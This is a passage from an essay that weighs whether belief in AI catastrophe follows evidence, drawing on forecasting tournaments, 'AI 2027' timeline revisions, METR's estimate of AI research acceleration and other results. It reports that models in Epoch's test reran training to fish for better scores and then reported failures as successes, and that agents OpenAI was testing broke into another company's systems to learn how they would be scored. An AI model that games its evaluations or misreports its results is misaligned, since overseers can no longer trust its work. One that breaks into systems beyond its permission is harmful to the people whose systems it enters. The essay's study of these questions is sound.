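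Critics have interests too, although usually less money is involved. A campaign group needs its members to stay alarmed, and academics can build careers on exposing exaggeration. Belsunces Gonçalves contributes to hype studies, a new field whose first conference took place in Barcelona in September 2025.

If a company would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the announcement should neither raise nor lower our confidence that AGI is near. Explaining why investors keep funding AGI doesn't show that nobody can build it. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as technically infeasible, but that claim needs its own evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have no obvious product to sell, mostly expect AGI this century. We should give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as a company reporting that its safety measures failed,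 and to results that outsiders can reproduce.

### Arguments that a listener can't refute

Most people can't check the technical arguments. They may hear a persuasive case for an intelligence explosion, fail to find a mistake in it, and still feel that it must be wrong. Scott Alexander defends this reaction in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013.

The essay grew out of Alexander's reading of the crank histories that Cegłowski mentions in his talk. One was Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history. It seemed obviously correct to Alexander until he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. After other cranks had convinced him of incompatible explanations of Noah's flood, such as the fall of Atlantis and a meteor strike, he gave up judging such arguments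 and decided to believe the professors.

He defends this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments on a subject convince you just as often as true ones, being convinced is not evidence, so you should keep the credence you had before. He thinks that for most people, taking strange ideas seriously is nearly always a mistake, since anyone who accepts every argument they can't answer is at the mercy of swindlers and extremists. Even the cleverest people he knows protect themselves by not acting on some arguments they can't answer. He has never heard a coherent refutation of Pascal's mugging, for example, but has never met anyone who fully lives by it.

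The rule justifies less than Alexander claims. He says that when someone gives him a good argument for an unorthodox theory of the early Bronze Age, he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. But the rule only justifies keeping his previous credence, which need not be zero. Suppose that 2 in every 100 alarming claims are true, and that a listener finds all the true ones and half the false ones convincing. Of every 100 claims, 51 will convince her, and 2 of those will be true, so a convincing argument should raise her credence from 2% to about 4%. That is far too low for her to believe the claim, but it would be a high probability for a catastrophe.

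One objection is that the same policy would have rejected some true and important arguments. In 1939, six years before atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the physicist Leo Szilard argued that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. This would have sounded like science fiction to most people. Enrico Fermi gave it about a 10% chance and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard, whom Bengio quotes, thought the conservative response was to assume it would happen and take precautions.

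Alexander accepts the general point. He says people who lack this defence are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The defence therefore works for most people only because a few others lack it.

It also combines two rules, ignoring clever arguments for strange conclusions and trusting the experts, which conflict when the experts make the clever arguments. One of Alexander's readers, a law student, gives the example of compulsory sterilisation in America, for which respected scientists and lawyers made very convincing cases. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Someone who refused to let a clever argument overrule their conscience would have rejected sterilisation and so gone against the experts.

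A listener who hears that AI might kill everyone faces a similar difficulty. Velikovsky had almost every archaeologist against him, but Bengio and Yann LeCun are equally eminent, have often debated this risk and still disagree, so she can't decide just by believing the professors. Alexander's other model is the doctor who ignores exciting new studies until enough trials have settled the matter. This works well for drugs, but nobody can run repeated trials of whether a superintelligent machine will destroy humanity.

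She can still separate what she believes from what she is willing to do. Szilard didn't have to be sure of a chain reaction to want precautions. If the experts' disagreement leaves her with a credence of a few per cent, she can reasonably want her government to inspect AI laboratories and still refuse to give up her career or savings over an argument she can't answer.

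## How the forecasts have fared

Someone who can't answer an argument can still check how well the people making it have predicted events. If believers in these scenarios follow the evidence, they should have forecast recent events at least as well as the doubters and revised their estimates up or down as the news warranted. If they believe because the scenarios appeal to them aesthetically, they should have expected too much too soon and changed their estimates little after a run of dull news.

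### The tournament of 2022

The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Its 169 participants were given 172 questions, some about the year 2100 and others about the next few years. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the short-range questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasts scored.

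Four of those questions were about AI. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
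| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more on every question. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this should count. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities:

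$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

If the four results were separate pieces of evidence, someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would end up about 98% confident in the experts' view. But a single burst of progress lay behind all four, so together they are much weaker evidence than that. If we count them as one result, using the averages, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5 and the same person ends up 72% confident.

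The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Someone who predicted dramatic technical change just because they liked the idea would have had a similar record.

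Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

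Many experts in the tournament, however, thought extinction very unlikely, so the institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were close to zero. If the people who gave high estimates had been swayed by stories of catastrophe, they should have scored worse than average, and if they understood AI better, they should have scored better. Neither pattern appeared, although a comparison based on 38 questions on several subjects could easily miss a modest one.

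A second analysis of the tournament is more favourable to the critics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people's long-range forecasts would be. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, changed neither side's views much. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if everyone were carefully weighing the evidence. It is easier to understand if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when no result will soon show whether they were right.

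The extreme long-range forecasts may have an innocent explanation. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion around 2040 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024, since on that view the years before the explosion look fairly ordinary. The pattern therefore fits both accounts. The worriers also misjudged other people, evidently thinking their case more persuasive than it was. That mistake is harder to excuse, because the question was about the present and had a known answer.

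### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive experiment, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

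The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to the small fall among the concerned, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' longer hours count slightly against Cegłowski's idea that people come to believe in AI risk because they enjoy long arguments about it. But the sceptics may only have been more conscientious, since the institute noticed that they also met deadlines more often and answered more emails.

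Participants then searched for a "crux", a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect is so small because, by Bayes' rule, moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

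Both sides put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 at around 90%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, while the sceptics gave 2450. The concerned put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

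The two groups' dates reflected different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they believed in it.

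This is close to what critics of AI alarm have long suspected, but it doesn't show which side is biased, because people can trust a long argument out of a weakness for elegant ideas or distrust it out of a failure to think ahead. The experiment was small, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, helped choose the concerned participants. Its clearest result is that eight weeks of good arguments hardly moved anyone, which suggests that both sides' probability estimates rest largely on starting assumptions they find hard to put into words.

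### How the authors of "AI 2027" changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has documented its changes of mind in unusual detail. The table, based on its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, shows the year by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each thought artificial general intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving. The earliest figures are rough. Definitions of artificial general intelligence also varied, but the team now uses the term for AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually every mental task.

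| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Some of the reasons they give are clearly based on evidence. In 2022 Lifland moved his date earlier after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests in the tournament. In July 2025 he moved it later after correcting errors in the "AI 2027" model and seeing signs that AI tools could slow programmers down. Other reasons are weaker. He can't fully remember why he moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI soon.

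Lifland had tried to correct for that sort of influence in 2021 by discounting the views of people who work on AI and its safety. He assumed that they are biased towards early dates, or join the field because they already expect them. A year later he admitted that he had underestimated the pace of progress. The discount was reasonable, but it gave him no information about how fast AI would improve.

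In 2025 the forecasts moved to later dates, which is one of the better pieces of evidence against a simple aesthetic account. "AI 2027" had made its authors famous for the year in its title, but within months they moved their forecasts further past that year because progress looked slower than the scenario had described. Several newspapers then reported that the group had postponed the end of the world. The group objected that it had never been confident of 2027.

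A critic could reply that the team has only delayed the events it predicts, as a preacher can postpone the apocalypse without doubting it. This has some force, because the team still expects superintelligence, and a date is the easiest part of a prophecy to change. But the team has also checked the story's predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70% to 90% and listed predictions that had been wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, AI companies were less secure than the story had said, and a survey question used to track public attention to AI had shown no increase.

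The overall grade of 65% came mainly from test scores, data centres and similar measures. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to speeding up research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, had reached only 17% of what the team predicted for that point. Someone, apparently one of the scenario's authors, replied that the leading company's revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is only indirect evidence that AI speeds up research.

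Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander worked on the sequel, *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly review. Still, the earlier scenario came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people expected anything of the kind. Kokotajlo's mistakes included expecting AI propaganda to work better than it has.

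In 2026, by contrast, the dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. From then on the group also assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so its later forecasts are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Three methods of extrapolation gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group says it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing its numbers.

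The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would then be multiplying the pace of progress by

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of "AI 2027". They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

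The speed-up surprised them. Three months earlier their own model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given it a probability below 4%. The best-known believers underestimated the acceleration, which people carried away by a dramatic story should have overestimated. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra likewise reported, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, that her January forecasts of AI's programming ability in 2026 already looked much too conservative, ten months before they were due.

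Such a large surprise should have made the group doubt the measurement as well as the model. For one of its new forecasts, it kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Fewer than one in 25 of the original simulations matched, so that date comes from a small, unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

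Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the danger very seriously but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that many of those overreacting are belatedly correcting an earlier mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

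His complaint suggests a test, which is that a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Someone who can predict that the next piece of news will make them expect AI sooner should expect it sooner already. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier. He moved it later for most of 2025, then earlier throughout 2026. The changes of direction are what we would expect from someone following the news. The long runs in one direction suggest that he often moved too little at first, although the news itself may have come in runs.

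### Brain emulation: a complete map and no upload

In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other collaborators. It covers about 166,700 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion, about half a million times as many. Unlike the earlier fly maps, this map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body, so researchers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated fly.

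Within days, videos on social media seemed to show the fly's brain playing *Beat Saber* and *Doom*, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Some viewers believed somebody had uploaded a fly, and at least one worried people were torturing it.

Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run the full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained so heavily on a single song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had attached a flexible learning system to the map or adjusted the map's connections by training. Such a system could learn the game more or less regardless of whose brain the wiring came from.

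Like the worm's wiring diagram, the map leaves out much of what a faithful simulation would need, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. In a 2024 simulation, Philip Shiu and colleagues worked around these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and scaling all the connections by a single number, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons involved in feeding. This was a success for wiring diagrams, and it suggests that even a greatly simplified simulation can reproduce some behaviour. Fly brains are a favourable case, though, because their wiring is much the same from one fly to the next, while a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning.

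One forecast in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap has already proved too optimistic. On its faster trend, $1 million would buy $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2019, enough to run its simplest useful model of a human brain. The first publicly confirmed supercomputer to reach that speed, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. This error matters less than it might seem, because the lack of biological measurements is a bigger obstacle than the lack of computing power.

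The reaction to the fly is the clearest recent case of aesthetic pull, because a video of an insect playing a game convinced people of something the science did not support. Those people were mostly social-media users, though, and specialists corrected them. Progress so far has been fast in brain mapping and slow in everything else, which looks consistent with neuroscientists' forecast of human brain emulation in about 2125.

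### The intelligence explosion: faster research, incomplete researchers

METR based the estimate that changed so many forecasts on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. METR used a combined score from many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year after that. The 95% interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9 times.

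Outsiders can't check the most important steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the 80% share for AI was explicitly a guess. Anthropic had a commercial reason for secrecy, since the details might help competitors. But it was also selling shares to the public at about this time, and investors tend to like a company whose product speeds up its own development. METR is independent and could publish its conclusions freely, so its estimate is more credible than a company announcement, but still far weaker than a result others can reproduce.

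Anthropic reported a similar trend in September 2026. It estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The best contrary evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment that tested whether AI systems could make a discovery from scratch. Human researchers had recently published a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two leading models whose training data predated its publication, gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, and told them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

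Neither model came close to matching the human method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for the extra time its own method took, apparently by adapting older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave a better score, and Fable 5 wrote privately that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then reported their results as successes. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of its result, so the models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

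These results are compatible with METR's, because an assistant that can't make a discovery alone can still help people make theirs twice as fast by writing code and running experiments. Other tests show similar unevenness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks a computer can mark, which don't include choosing a good research question.

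How much this matters in practice is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. "AI 2027" was off by a factor of more than 100 in both cases. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses test results to measure how much work AI can take over, but a smaller one for METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerned the rate of improvement.

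Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide them or contribute. The company attributed the unusually strong results of its latest model to more computing power and better organisation. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October statement deserves more weight because it included figures and the company passed up a chance to boast. The situation may also have changed by November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser definition.

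In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of speed can't show whether the gains will keep growing or fade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. Thorstad's warning about diminishing returns may still prove right, and people can now test it on machines, which nobody could do in 2024.

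The acceleration modestly favours the evidential account, because Good's 1965 argument implies a speed-up of this kind and one seems to have begun. The failures in Epoch's test fit both accounts, since a careful believer would expect AI to reach human level at some research tasks before others.

### Hostile AI: unwanted behaviour and limited ability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without permission. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would score them. Omohundro predicted roughly this kind of behaviour in 2008, when he argued that a machine with a harmless goal would acquire whatever helped it succeed. It also resembles ordinary cheating by systems whose training rewards high scores. The two explanations overlap, because Omohundro worries about what a capable system will do for the sake of a score.

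The episode looks more like the indifferent machine in Bostrom's writing than the robots in *The Terminator*, since nothing about it suggests hatred or a wish to rule. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment had said real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory. The Forecasting Research Institute collected its 2026 risk figures in May and June, before the break-in, so they can't show whether sceptics have since become more worried.

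Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims was low. METR reviewed the claim in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR based this judgment much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and, based on non-public evidence, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

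Pinker and Bostrom would both have expected the models' limited ability to keep the risk low at this stage. Pinker could point out that nobody has died and that companies are learning from each failure. Bostrom could answer that learning from failures works only while they are small, and that the models' abilities are growing quickly. The evidence now supports the weak form of the scenario, in which machines act against people's wishes and have some means to do so. There is very little evidence for or against the strong form, because no system has yet had the ability to disempower humanity.

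### Forecasts that failed

Vernor Vinge began his 1993 essay by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023 they did not, unless that year's language models count as the means. He also gave a wider range, 2005 to 2030, for when superhuman intelligence would actually be created, and that range has a few years left.

Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions, which makes his record easier to judge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that people would create most text by dictation in 2009, and that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of a human brain by 2019. In 2010 he graded his own forecasts for 2009 and found 86% correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who had tested the Maes–Garreau law, asked volunteers to grade them too, and their grades split fairly evenly between right and wrong.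 He later had volunteers grade 105 predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half plainly false. Kurzweil usually foresaw the direction of change but expected it too early, as we might expect from someone who trusted a smooth curve. His best-known dates are still in the future. He predicted human-level AI by 2029, which no longer looks eccentric, and the singularity by 2045.

The most instructive failure is molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that escaped assemblers might consume the living world. Like the case for an intelligence explosion, his argument started from an existence proof (living cells already build things from molecules), moved on to machines that make more machines, and ended with either abundance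 or extinction.

Forty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that such a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler answered that his designs needed no such fingers, and the dispute ended without a decisive experiment. Part of Drexler's forecast came true. In 1981 he proposed designing new proteins as a first step, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so, but the later steps have not followed.

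Some of the same people believed both the nanotechnology story and the AI story. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Ben Garfinkel cited this in 2022 as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky about AI. The early forecast doesn't refute his present arguments, which he developed later, but it fits the aesthetic account uncomfortably well, because his AI story has the same sudden breakthrough, short deadline and human extinction.

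A fair count of the failed forecasts includes those that expected too little. The tournament's participants, Lifland in 2022, and Cotra and the AI Futures Project in 2026 all underestimated AI, while enthusiasts for nanotechnology, carbon capture and cheap hydrogen expected too much from those technologies. A love of grand futures would explain the overestimates but not the underestimates. Errors in the AI forecasts also showed up quickly, because researchers kept building systems and measuring them. Nobody ever had a molecular assembler to measure from year to year, so people could go on believing in one for decades.
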